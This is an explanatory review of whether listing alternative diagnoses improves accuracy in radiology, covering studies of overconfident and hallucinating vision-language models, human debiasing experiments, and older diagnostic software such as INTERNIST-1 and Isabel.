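Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the diagnosis is more likely right than wrong. A model that answers every case at full confidence and gets 120 right and 80 wrong scores 400 points. If it could recognize in advance 50 of the cases it would get wrong and answer "I don't know" to those, it would score 900 with no more medical knowledge. The CRASH Lab found that several real models would have scored much higher by answering less often. Models with publicly available weights and models trained specifically for medicine were the worst in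 this respect. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence.

The lab ranks accuracy separately, and the order is different. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and was right almost as often as the radiologists. But no model scored above 758 on the confidence-weighted measure, so Gemini was at least 230 points behind the radiologists on that measure. Much of that gap must come from the confidence it attached to its answers. The lab's third ranking is based on whether a model passes the right cases to a person, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 came first.

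The confidence-weighted score tests overconfidence better than accuracy does, but it does not fully test calibration. If lower confidence only reduces the points at stake, a model gets the best expected score by reporting full confidence in any diagnosis with a probability above 50%. It could then score well while treating a 55% chance and a 95% chance alike. The score also does not measure whether the images support a diagnosis, because a confident, correct guess earns the same 10 points as a diagnosis based on careful comparison.

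### When the history changes the findings

The first RadLE test gave the models an image without a patient history. A patient's age and symptoms should affect the diagnosis but not the model's description of the image. Shi and Tong (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model*, found cases in which age and symptoms apparently affected both.

One study tested Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, on 42 patients with bone tumors or similar lesions, all with biopsy results. The researchers photographed the scans from a monitor with a handheld phone to imitate the pictures that doctors at small clinics in China send to specialists. The model received these photographs with the patient's age, sex, brief history and lesion location. For every patient, the prompt required it to describe the images, give a ranked differential of the three most likely diagnoses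 and recommend a next step.

Shi and Tong ran each case under four conditions. They prompted the model to act as either a radiologist or an orthopedic oncologist, and ran it with or without retrieval, in which software searches a reference library and adds relevant passages to the prompt. The library contained a textbook of bone and joint imaging and a set of American cancer guidelines.

| Role in the prompt | Top-1, without retrieval | Top-1, with retrieval | Top-3, without retrieval | Top-3, with retrieval |
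|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 29% | 14% | 36% | 24% |
| Orthopedic oncologist | 19% | 17% | 33% | 33% |

Even without retrieval, the three-item list omitted the correct disease in about two-thirds of cases, and asking for alternatives could not make up for that.

Some of the errors began with the patient's age. A 47-year-old woman had a harmless bone cyst with smooth, regular edges in her upper arm. Under all four conditions the model favored cancer, and it described ill-defined margins and spread into soft tissue that the images did not show. In one condition it reported a Codman triangle, a raised edge of new bone that suggests an aggressive tumor. The model seems to have based its diagnosis on her age and then reported findings to match.

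Shi and Tong criticize the model a little too harshly here. Metastasis is a sensible diagnosis to consider first in an older adult with a destructive bone lesion, and the model had no information about their deliberate exclusion of patients with metastases from the study. Its prior probability for metastasis was reasonable for an ordinary hospital. Inventing the lesion's margins was the more serious fault, because it removed the evidence that should have lowered that probability.

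A history of injury had a similar effect in the case of a 15-year-old boy with osteosarcoma, a bone cancer. His MRI showed a soft-tissue mass almost 13 cm long. In the radiologist role, the model diagnosed a fracture through the growth plate, and with retrieval it described the mass as swelling and bleeding in the bone marrow. In the oncologist role, it still did not recognize the mass but kept a tumor on its list of possible diagnoses, which Shi and Tong attribute to the boy's age and the instructions in the prompt. That answer was safer for the boy but rested on no better evidence.

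Age also led the model to discount a correct diagnosis. A 42-year-old man had an osteosarcoma at the wrist, a disease that textbooks associate with teenagers. In the oncologist role, the model described bone destruction and a mass breaking through the bone's surface. It ranked giant cell tumor, which is usually benign, first and osteosarcoma third, as less likely given his age and history. The findings pointed toward osteosarcoma, but the model gave more weight to which patients usually get the disease. The model was usually right when a patient with osteosarcoma fit the textbook profile, though it is hard to know how much the scan contributed to those answers.

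Retrieved text shifted some answers toward malignant or rare diseases. In one case, a six-year-old girl with five days of pain had an aneurysmal bone cyst, which is benign. Without retrieval, the model suggested other benign lesions, but with retrieval it suggested Ewing sarcoma (a childhood cancer) and acute bone infection. It cited the five days of pain as consistent with infection and described the cyst as widespread swelling in the bone marrow. Shi and Tong had kept the textbook's chapters on infection because infections can mimic tumors, and they hoped the chapters would help the model tell the two apart.

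In another patient, the model first identified a chondroblastoma, a benign tumor, near the knee end of the thigh bone in its reasoning. After retrieval, it dropped that diagnosis from its top three and added adamantinoma, which accounts for at most 0.4% of primary bone tumors and usually occurs in the shin. A longer list of candidates can make a diagnosis worse if the model does not consider how rare each one is.

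The effect of retrieval on accuracy is less certain than these cases suggest. In the radiologist role, retrieval turned seven correct first choices into wrong ones and corrected one. Shi and Tong report a P value of .03, but with only eight changed results, an exact test gives about .07. They also searched an English library with Chinese prompts, using search software built mainly for English, so many of the retrieved passages may have been poor matches. They tested a compressed model on a laptop with degraded photographs, and stronger models may make these errors less often. The cases still show that requiring a differential does not stop a model from adjusting its findings to fit its diagnosis.

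### Accuracy and confident errors

Yesil (December 2026) reported in *Model Scaling Diverges Clinical Accuracy and Safety in Radiology* that increasing the size, context length and computing effort of clinical language models improves average accuracy but raises the risk of confident errors that contradict the evidence. The underlying study supports a narrower conclusion.

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. The questions were text only, so a model could not misread an image. A radiologist had labeled each wrong option by whether acting on it could plausibly cause serious harm. The researchers measured confidence by how consistently a model chose the same option when asked a question repeatedly. This differs from the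 stated confidence used to judge calibration. They counted an answer as dangerously overconfident if it was wrong, clinically risky and highly consistent.

| What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerously overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Passages from a single search | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| A report from a multi-step search | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
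| As much retrieved text as would fit | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |
| An expert's explanation supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same explanation plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The multi-step search made the models more accurate than a single search did, but also more often dangerously overconfident. Based on the averages, about 24% of wrong answers were dangerously overconfident after a single search and 37% after the multi-step one. Yesil's summary still goes too far, because neither search raised the average rate of dangerous overconfidence above the rate with the question alone, and both reduced contradictions of the evidence.

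Wind and colleagues say their study cannot isolate the effect of model size. The models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, but they also differed in design and training. The study did find that where accuracy was higher, confidence in the remaining wrong answers also tended to be higher, by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point of accuracy. A doctor using a more accurate system would therefore see fewer errors, but the system's confidence would give less warning of each one.

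The expert explanations produced the largest improvement, which is unsurprising because the experts wrote them knowing the correct answers. This improvement is the most that good evidence could achieve. Even with these explanations, the models' average confidence in the remaining high-risk wrong answers was 85%.

Agreement between models was a poor safeguard against wrong answers. Wind and colleagues grouped models in threes and took each group's majority vote. When the models received only the question, all three chose the same wrong option on an average of 5.9% of questions. Three models that share a misconception provide little more evidence than one model, just as two images of the same restricted diffusion provide little more evidence than one image.

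Multiple-choice questions also provide what a differential is meant to provide, a short list of alternatives that includes the right answer. The models still chose a high-risk wrong option 12% of the time when they had only the question. On the worst question, all 34 models answered incorrectly, and 33 chose an option the radiologist had labeled high-risk.

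## Does considering alternatives make human diagnosis more accurate?

Radiologists miss findings more often than they misinterpret them, which limits how much a differential could improve their accuracy. The most widely used breakdown of their errors comes from *Fool me twice* (Kim and Mansfield, 2014). According to *Errors in Radiology*, two radiologists reviewed 656 examinations with delayed diagnoses for that study and sorted the 1,269 errors they found into twelve types. The table shows the shares for eight of those types, as reported in *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging*.

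| Type of error | What happened | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reading | The radiologist missed a visible finding | 42% |
| Satisfaction of search | The radiologist found one abnormality and missed another | 22% |
| Faulty reasoning | The radiologist saw the finding but linked it to the wrong disease | 9% |
| Location | The finding lay outside the area of interest | 7% |
| Satisfaction of report | The radiologist relied too much on an earlier report | 6% |
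| Prior examination | The radiologist did not make proper use of earlier scans | 5% |
| Lack of knowledge | The radiologist saw the finding but did not know enough to interpret it | 3% |
| Over-reading | The radiologist gave a finding more importance than it deserved | 1% |

Under-reading and the two kinds of "satisfaction" make up 70% of the errors. A differential mainly addresses faulty reasoning, lack of knowledge and over-reading, which make up 13%.

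*Let us talk about mistakes* draws on the same data but puts under-reading at 82% rather than 42%, probably because it counts the share of examinations rather than the share of errors. Forty-two percent of the 1,269 errors is about 533, which is 81% of the 656 examinations. By the same calculation, faulty reasoning affected up to 17% of the examinations.

The sample may also exaggerate the share of missed findings because it contains only delayed diagnoses. A tumor that nobody sees is more likely to cause a delay than one that a radiologist sees, misidentifies and sends for biopsy. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes a larger share of errors, 20 to 40%, to misinterpretation. It also describes a 1992 study in which Renfrew and colleagues classified 182 cases from problem-case conferences at an American teaching hospital. Faulty reasoning, which explicitly included differentials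 that were too limited, was one of the two most common categories.

Radiologists can miss an abnormality even when they look at it. In *Seeing isn't necessarily believing*, 21 radiologists wore eye trackers while they dictated findings on 16 bone and joint X-ray cases. In most of their errors, they looked directly at the abnormality for more than a second but did not make the diagnosis. Radiologists may therefore have seen and dismissed some of the findings that a later reviewer calls "missed", and a reason to suspect another disease could have changed that decision.

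### High confidence on hard X-rays

A doctor who feels sure has little reason to look for alternatives, and doctors can feel sure of answers that are mostly wrong. גואטה (2026), *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* ("80% confidence, only 37% success"), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study in *Radiology* led by Eyal Bercovich of the University of Haifa and Rambam hospital, with Rakefet Ackerman of the Technion. In the study, 28 radiologists and 50 other clinicians, including orthopedists and pediatricians, read bone X-rays from a set of 48 hospital images of varying difficulty. They made 2,806 decisions about whether an X-ray showed a tumor or normal bone. On the hard cases, only about 37% of their answers were right, but their confidence stayed at about 80%.

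Guessing between two possible answers would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 37% means that the hard images tended to point readers toward the wrong answer. That would also explain why the readers did not feel unsure. The figures cover all 78 participants, so they do not show how overconfident the radiologists among them were. They are also a poor guide to the error rate in a normal working day, which depends heavily on the mix of cases. *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology* cites an error rate of 33% on films that contain an abnormality and about 4% in ordinary practice, where many films are normal.

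*Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* measures the gap for medical students in dermatology with the over-under index, which runs from −1 (extreme underconfidence) to +1 (extreme overconfidence). The hard X-rays would give about +0.43. But this average doesn't measure how well a person's confidence distinguishes their right answers from their wrong ones, which also matters to patients. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* calls this resolution and separates it from calibration. If considering alternatives made a doctor 20 points less confident about every X-ray, it could improve the doctor's average calibration without helping to decide which X-ray to show a colleague. A useful differential should lower confidence more when the first answer is wrong than when it is right.

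### Reasons against an answer

Thinking of reasons against an answer can reduce overconfidence. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers. When people wrote down reasons for and against both answers before choosing, their confidence matched their accuracy much better. In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason supporting it, a reason contradicting it, or one of each. Only the contradicting reasons helped, apparently because people think of supporting reasons without prompting.

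A radiologist who lists only the evidence for an abscess is much like the participants in Koriat and colleagues' study who wrote a supporting reason. Asking the radiologist for the strongest evidence against an abscess should help more. However, the exercise gave participants no new facts, and it mainly made their confidence more appropriate rather than increasing the number of correct answers.

A general instruction to be careful does not seem to have the same effect. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had students with strong views on capital punishment evaluate research on whether it deters crime. Students still favored research that agreed with them when told to be as objective and unbiased as possible, but not when told to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

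The alternative need not be the opposite of the first answer, which matters in medicine because "not an abscess" is hard to reason about. In *Multiple Explanation* (1995), Hirt and Markman asked people to explain a possible outcome of an event and then judge how likely each outcome was. Explaining one outcome made people favor it. Explaining a second reduced this bias, even when it was not the opposite of the first, and seemed to prompt people to think of further possibilities on their own. But the second outcome had to be plausible, so padding a differential with diseases the doctor doesn't take seriously should have little effect.

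In *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, Arkes, Faust, Guilmette and Hart (1988) tested a similar method on neuropsychologists, who read a case history with several possible diagnoses. Those who were told the supposedly correct diagnosis overestimated the probability they would have given it beforehand. Writing down one reason why each diagnosis might be right reduced this bias. But these participants had already been told the diagnosis, so the experiment did not test whether writing down reasons would help them find the right one.

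### Naming the other possibilities

Naming the alternatives can lower a doctor's confidence even without any reasons against the first diagnosis. Tversky and Koehler (1994) explained why in *Support Theory*. They proposed that people judge a probability by comparing how much support, or evidence, each description brings to mind:

judged probability of A rather than B = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Here s(A) is the support for description A. People usually think of less support for a description that covers several possibilities without naming them than for the same possibilities named separately. For example, students estimated a 58% probability that a death was from natural causes. When other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their estimates added up to 73%.

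Suppose a radiologist's support for an abscess is 6 and the support for "something else" is 4. The judged probability of an abscess is then 60%. If the radiologist replaces "something else" with metastasis, glioblastoma and hematoma, with support of 3, 2 and 1, the support for the alternatives rises to 6 and the judged probability of an abscess falls to 50%, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

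*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler, Liberman and Tversky, 1995) reports this effect among physicians who read a description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Some physicians judged the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. Others received a list that named three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list. The two original diagnoses therefore received a combined 31% instead of 50%.

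The experiment cannot show that the lower figure is more accurate, because the patient was hypothetical and had no true diagnosis to compare it with. In another of their experiments, separate groups of physicians each judged the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a patient with a heart attack. The outcomes ranged from death in the hospital to survival for more than ten years, and only one could happen. The average probabilities added up to 164%, so physicians tended to overestimate whichever outcome they were asked to judge.

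If a doctor splits a leading diagnosis of "abscess" into bacterial, tuberculous and fungal abscess, the total probability given to abscess should tend to rise, just as it falls when the alternatives are split. A longer differential corrects overconfidence only if the doctor had been neglecting the alternatives. If the original probability was about right, the longer list could make it too low.

### Incomplete lists and long lists

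People also fail to notice how much a list leaves out. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested this with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had branches for problems such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and one for "all other problems". People who saw it assigned an average of 7.8% of failures to that last branch.

The researchers then removed several major branches. According to the estimates from the full diagram, "all other problems" should now have received 46.8%, but people gave it only 14%. They gave nearly all of the missing share to the causes still on the page, which rose from about 53% to 86%. Experienced car mechanics made the same kind of mistake.

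The experiment suggests that adding "other" to the end of a differential will not make its percentages trustworthy, because people assign "other" far too low a probability. It also means that a neat but incomplete differential can be worse than none if it leads a doctor to stop looking. One response to this problem was diagnostic software, which can list diseases a doctor has forgotten.

Asking for a long list of alternatives has a different drawback. In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) told people how a historical conflict had ended and asked them to list either two or ten other ways it might have ended. Those asked for ten found the task difficult and became more convinced that the actual outcome had been likely, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that there were few real alternatives.

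The task concerned hindsight about a war, and doctors often have alternatives memorized, so the result may not fully apply to them. A radiologist can easily recite the seven causes in MAGIC DR. But one who struggles to produce a tenth cause of a ring-enhancing lesion might well conclude that the first was right. It is probably better to ask for two or three serious alternatives than for ten.

### Trials of deliberate reflection

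The closest human equivalent of a tested differential is deliberate reflection, a procedure that Sílvia Mamede and Henk Schmidt developed for doctors. The doctor reads a case and writes down a first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected but are absent. The doctor then asks what else the patient could have if the first diagnosis were wrong, repeats these steps for each alternative, and ranks all the diagnoses.

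In *Effects of Reflective Practice on the Accuracy of Medical Diagnoses* (2008), Mamede, Schmidt and Penaforte had 42 internal medicine residents diagnose some written cases quickly and others after reflection. Reflection made the residents more accurate on complex, unusual cases but made no difference on routine ones.

In *Effect of Availability Bias and Reflective Reasoning on Diagnostic Accuracy*, Mamede and colleagues (2010) then tried to induce an error and reverse it. They had 36 residents evaluate cases with known diagnoses and later diagnose new cases, some of which resembled the earlier ones but had a different cause. Second-year residents did worse on the similar cases than on the others because they tended to repeat the diagnosis they had recently seen. Their accuracy improved when they went back over the cases using deliberate reflection, so they had the knowledge to reject the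 familiar diagnosis but had not used it the first time.

These experiments gave doctors extra time as well as a procedure, so either could have produced the benefit. In *The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (2014), Norman and colleagues tested the effect of time by telling one group of residents to diagnose cases as quickly as they could and another to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer per case, but the two groups were almost equally accurate, at about 45%. Slowing down is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, so doctors who benefit from reflection probably do so by comparing particular findings with particular diseases.

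Even the full procedure does not always work. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018) found that guided reflection had no effect on medical students' diagnostic accuracy. Students may know too little about the alternatives to benefit from comparing them, or the procedure may have been too short and unfamiliar to help.

Staal and colleagues (2022) combined such results in *Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy of Cognitive Reasoning Tools for the Workplace Setting*, a meta-analysis of trials of checklists, guided reflection and similar aids. After excluding three studies that trained people to use the tool beforehand, they found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). If scores follow a bell curve, an average doctor with such a tool would do better than about 58% of doctors without one. The benefit is real but small, and most of the evidence comes from written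 cases in which someone has already collected the findings, whereas a radiologist has to extract them from the image.

### Checklists

Checklists seem to work better when they contain medical information than when they contain warnings about errors in thinking. Shimizu, Matsumoto and Tokuda (2013) compared the two kinds among medical students in *Effects of the Use of Differential Diagnosis Checklist and General De-biasing Checklist*. A list of possible diagnoses for the patient's symptom improved accuracy on difficult cases, but a general checklist with prompts to pause and reconsider did not. The list of diagnoses could help students without improving their reasoning, by reminding them of the right answer.

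In radiology, researchers have mostly tested checklists as a way to find abnormalities. *Can a Checklist Reduce SOS Errors in Chest Radiography?* (Berbaum et al., 2006) found that a checklist did not reduce satisfaction of search (SOS) errors, in which a reader finds one abnormality and misses another. In *Systematic Viewing in Radiology* (Kok et al., 2016), students who were taught to inspect chest X-rays in a fixed order looked at the images more systematically but did not detect more abnormalities.

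Readers were not asked to weigh one disease against another in either experiment, so the results are not direct evidence against differentials. But they make it less likely that a structured procedure will fix the largest group of errors in Kim and Mansfield's classification. Although the reflection trials are more encouraging, they mostly involved internal medicine, so radiologists cannot assume the same benefit on scans.

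Considering a disease can send a reader back to the image, as it might have for the boy with tuberculosis, but it can also distort what the reader sees. In *Believing Is Seeing*, LeBlanc, Brooks and Norman (2002) showed people photographs of patients with visible signs of disease and suggested a diagnosis. People reported more of the features that fit the suggested diagnosis, whether it was right or wrong. Considering tuberculosis could therefore lead a reader to report damage in normal ribs, much as Qwen3-VL described ragged margins on a smooth bone cyst. Suggesting several diagnoses at once may be safer than suggesting one, because the reader then has reason to look for conflicting features.

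### Missing knowledge or biased thinking

Whether a differential can prevent an error depends on what caused the error. In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, Norman and colleagues (2017) argue that gaps in knowledge cause many of the errors that others blame on bias. A doctor who has never heard of Joubert syndrome cannot include it in a differential, and one who does not know how it differs from other diseases cannot judge whether it fits the case. Norman and colleagues conclude that teaching doctors to recognize biases is ineffective, but that helping them reorganize their knowledge brings small but consistent benefits.

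In *Ineffectiveness of Cognitive Forcing Strategies to Reduce Biases in Diagnostic Reasoning* (2014), Sherbino and colleagues taught medical students to recognize two biases, one of them satisfaction of search, and to force themselves to consider other possibilities. The trained students made the errors associated with these biases about as often as untrained students did. This is fairly direct evidence against the idea that awareness of a bias protects people from it, though the participants were students and the training was brief.

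Experts also have trouble agreeing on which errors are due to bias. In *Is Bias in the Eye of the Beholder?* (2017), Zwaan and colleagues asked doctors with an interest in diagnostic error to look for biases in written cases that were identical except for the outcome. The doctors found about twice as many biases when the outcome implied the diagnosis had been wrong, and they disagreed on which biases were present.

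That casts doubt on one possible argument from Kim and Mansfield's data, in which faulty reasoning was three times as common as lack of knowledge. *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* defines faulty reasoning as linking a finding to the wrong disease mostly because of cognitive biases, so a reviewer who chooses that label has already decided why the error happened. In the two cases that Renfrew and colleagues attributed to lack of knowledge, the radiologist had also identified the finding and linked it to the wrong cause, so another reviewer could easily have called them faulty reasoning.

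The stronger evidence for bias comes from experiments in which the same people do worse when the context misleads them. In the eye-tracking study, the researchers paired some X-rays with histories that pointed away from the correct diagnosis, and accuracy fell by about 40%. The misleading histories affected both experienced and less experienced radiologists. Branch, Santana and Hegdé similarly report in *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* that radiologists can overlook breast cancer on a mammogram when they have earlier diagnostic information. A lack of knowledge does not explain why a radiologist would recognize a disease with one history and miss it with another.

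But the errors in these experiments are not necessarily all due to bias. A history is legitimate evidence, so a radiologist who trusts a false one will make more errors even with perfect reasoning. The reasoning is at fault when the radiologist gives the history so much weight that even a clear finding on the image doesn't change their conclusion. A fall in accuracy alone cannot distinguish this from reasonable trust in the history.

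*'Immunising' Physicians Against Availability Bias in Diagnostic Reasoning* (Mamede et al., 2020) brings the two explanations together. Residents practiced on diseases that resemble one another, concentrating on the findings that distinguish them. When the researchers later tried to induce an availability bias, these residents were less susceptible to it than others. The training made the misleading diagnosis easier to reject by teaching them discriminating findings, without teaching them about bias.

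If that is right, bias does most harm when a doctor knows little about the alternatives, and a differential helps most when the doctor knows how to tell them apart but has not yet thought about it. Advice for radiologists is consistent with this. *Improving the relationship between confidence and competence*, a review for radiology training, recommends greater competence, including subspecialization, and a better understanding of one's own thinking. David Larson, in the RSNA article on bias, thinks the most important practice may be for radiologists to get feedback on all their misses and discuss them with colleagues. A differential made at the workstation cannot provide that feedback, but it can record which alternatives the radiologist considered and why, so that someone can see which step went wrong when the biopsy result arrives.

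## What did software that lists possible diagnoses achieve before language models?

From the 1960s, programmers built differential diagnosis generators to help doctors consider diseases they might otherwise forget. The doctor entered the patient's findings, and the software compared them with stored descriptions of diseases and listed those that could explain them. Most of these programs covered general medicine, so the findings included symptoms and blood tests as well as scan results.

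### How INTERNIST-1 built a differential

*INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes an early program for listing possible diagnoses from the University of Pittsburgh. The program held profiles of more than 500 diseases, which took 15 person-years to compile, and recognized about 3,550 findings.

Each profile listed the findings that doctors had reported in a disease and gave each finding two ratings. Evoking strength measured how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and frequency measured how often patients with the disease had the finding. These correspond roughly to the two conditional probabilities in Bayes' rule, but the team set them by judgment because the medical literature rarely gave actual figures. A third rating, import, measured how important it was to explain a finding, regardless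 of the disease.

The doctor entered which findings were present and which were absent. For each finding that was present, the program retrieved every disease that could cause it. It then scored each disease on the combined list.

| Comparison | Rating used | Points, from lowest rating to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Finding present, and the disease explains it | Evoking strength, 0 to 5 | +1, +4, +10, +20, +40, +80 |
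| Finding expected in the disease, but absent | Frequency, 1 to 5 | −1, −4, −7, −15, −30 |
| Finding present, but the disease does not explain it | Import, 1 to 5 | −2, −6, −10, −20, −40 |

For alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver, jaundice added 4 points, and spider-shaped blood vessels on the skin and recent drinking added 10 each. If the patient had no tenderness over the liver, the score fell by 15 points to 9. An unexplained finding with an import of 4 would lower it by another 20, to −11. The penalty for an absent finding rose from 7 points for a sign that about half of patients with the disease have to 30 for one that nearly all have.

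The program judged a disease's score only against the scores of its competitors. It treated two diseases as competitors if together they explained no more of the findings than the better one did alone. It diagnosed the leading disease if no competitor remained, or if the nearest was at least 90 points behind, slightly more than the 80 points it gave for a finding that proves a disease by itself. Otherwise it asked more questions. When five or more diseases were within 45 points of the leader, it asked about findings that were common in them, so that negative answers would eliminate some. When only two to four were that close, it asked about findings that would separate them. If it had no useful questions left, it displayed the ranked list and reported that it could not resolve the differential.

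This procedure came close to a tested list with an option to abstain, but it had a serious exception. In one sample case, the program called for a spinal fluid result that nobody had obtained. Because the leading diagnosis was already close to the threshold, the program relaxed its criteria and made the diagnosis, when it should have left the question open.

Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-1 on 19 difficult published cases with 43 major diagnoses in total. They compared its diagnoses with those of the patients' hospital doctors and the experts who had discussed the cases. When a differential was unresolved, they called the diagnosis tentative and counted it as right only if the correct disease came first.

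| | Firm, right | Firm, wrong | Tentative, right | Tentative, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | 17 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Hospital doctors | 23 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Expert discussants | 29 | 11 | 6 | 2 |

The program found fewer of the diagnoses than either group of doctors. But 77% of its firm diagnoses were right, compared with 74% for the hospital doctors and 73% for the experts. Its tentative diagnoses were right 57% of the time, which suggests that it could tell, to some extent, which of its diagnoses were more reliable, although the numbers are small.

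The test also excluded cases that would have exposed the program's worst weakness, its missing diagnoses. The program's profiles covered an estimated 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and the team rejected 23 of the 42 cases it reviewed because a major diagnosis was missing from them. The program also counted related findings twice. Patients with high blood levels of one form of bilirubin usually have bilirubin in their urine too, but the program gave each finding full points, which unduly favored the most common explanation.

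### What doctors did with the lists

A doctor may not adopt the right diagnosis even when a program lists it. *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation* (Friedman, Elstein and Wolf, 1999) therefore measured doctors' own lists of diagnoses. The participants were 216 internal medicine faculty members, residents and final-year medical students at three American universities. Each person diagnosed 9 of 36 difficult cases, first alone and then with either the program Iliad, which gave estimated probabilities, or Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which grew out of INTERNIST-1.

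Users listed the right diagnosis in 39.5% of cases before consulting the software and 45.4% afterward. They added the right diagnosis in 232 cases and dropped it in 117, or about 15% of the cases in which they had listed it at first. Nobody reviewed the cases a second time without the software, so some of these changes may have come from thinking again.

Later research found similarly small benefits. *The Effectiveness of Electronic Differential Diagnoses (DDX) Generators* (Riches, Panagioti and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 36 articles. The software's list included the right diagnosis 70% of the time on average, but individual studies ranged from 25% to 98%. In five studies that compared doctors' or students' lists before and after they used a generator, the lists improved by an average of 0.15 standard deviations. This is slightly less than the 0.20 that Staal and colleagues found for checklists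 and guided reflection.

The 70% figure also overstates how useful the software was, because some of the lists were so long that they left doctors with nearly all the work of diagnosis. QMR averaged 48.5 diagnoses per case in one study, and in another the correct diagnosis came first only 23% of the time. *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems* tested four commercial programs on difficult cases, and Riches and colleagues report that experts considered only 21 to 46% of the suggestions appropriate.

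It is less clear that the length of the lists kept doctors from using them. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (Ramnarayan, Winrow and colleagues, 2006) tested a version of Isabel, a web-based generator, that showed junior doctors at four English children's units only ten suggestions. The doctors tried to open it in 8.6% of assessments and completed a consultation with it in fewer than 2%. Slow connections, missing passwords and a shortage of computers stopped many, and the doctors also had to type in their own diagnosis and plans before seeing any advice. Older programs required even more effort, and in one study QMR took up to four hours per case.

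When the junior doctors did use Isabel, they missed fewer important diagnoses. In the 104 cases with medical records, an expert panel judged that 45% of the doctors' lists omitted a diagnosis required for safe care before they used Isabel, and 33% did afterwards. In five more cases, Isabel suggested the missing diagnosis but the doctor ignored it. Doctors added the patient's final diagnosis to their list in only three cases, so the main benefit was safer lists rather than more correct answers. Two of the investigators later held shares in the company that sells Isabel.

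Less experienced users benefited more. Among the more junior doctors, the number of unsafe lists fell from 28 to 17, but among the more senior ones it fell only from 19 to 17. Students also gained the most in Friedman and colleagues' trial. Doctors were poor judges of when the software had helped them, since their ratings of its usefulness correlated only weakly with the measured improvement (r = 0.28). Leaving them to decide when to consult it is therefore questionable.

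### What the doctors entered

All these programs depended on a person to observe the patient and describe the findings. INTERNIST-1 accepted only findings described in its own vocabulary, which was sometimes too coarse. In one case, a swollen pancreas was pressing on the patient's stomach. The program could not distinguish this from pressure by a mass in the liver, and it wrongly diagnosed liver cancer.

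Isabel accepted ordinary language, but Ramnarayan and colleagues found that the quality of the entries still varied widely between doctors. They did not measure how much this affected the suggestions. Doctors may also enter mainly what fits the diagnosis they already have in mind, which would bias the software's list toward that diagnosis.

### Before or after a first diagnosis

One way to avoid that bias is to show doctors the list before they favor a diagnosis. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with 297 British general practitioners (GPs). Working online, each GP diagnosed nine simulated patients by requesting information about them. In every case, a disease more common than the correct diagnosis could explain some of the symptoms.

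One group of GPs worked unaided. Another group, before asking any questions, saw a list of possible diagnoses based only on the patient's background and main complaint. The last group gave a diagnosis, then saw a list of diseases that their questions had not yet ruled out. If a GP had found no tenderness in the chest wall, for instance, the list omitted inflammation of the rib cartilage. These GPs could then ask more questions and change their diagnosis.

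| Group | Correct diagnoses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| No list | 63% | 60–67% |
| List before any questions | 69% | 66–73% |
| List of diseases not yet excluded, after a first diagnosis | 65% | 62–70% |

Only the early list reliably improved on working unaided. The late list gave GPs exactly the alternatives they had failed to rule out, yet they seldom benefited, which is discouraging for anyone who wants a system to commit to a diagnosis and then check the alternatives. However, the confidence intervals for the early and late lists overlap, so the trial does not firmly establish that early is better.

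The early lists averaged 17 diagnoses and stayed on screen for at least 20 seconds, which suggests that a fairly long list can help if people read it. Every list also contained the right diagnosis, an advantage that real software lacks. The GPs who saw the early lists did not ask for detectably more information than the other GPs, so it is uncertain how the lists helped.

*Should electronic differential diagnosis support be used early or late in the diagnostic process?* (2021) tested Isabel with 190 Canadian students and doctors and found that it made a correct diagnosis more likely whether they used it early or late. *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) cites the same experiment as evidence that early use produces better lists. Both can be true, since a better list does not always lead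 to a better final answer.

Hautz and colleagues then tested early use of Isabel on real patients in four Swiss emergency departments, which alternated between periods with and without it in 2022 and 2023. During the Isabel periods, nurses urged doctors to consult it right after taking the history and examining the patient. The researchers counted signs that a diagnosis might have been poor, such as a changed diagnosis, unplanned medical care or death within 14 days. These occurred in 18% of the 559 patients in the Isabel periods and 18% of the 645 patients in the other periods.

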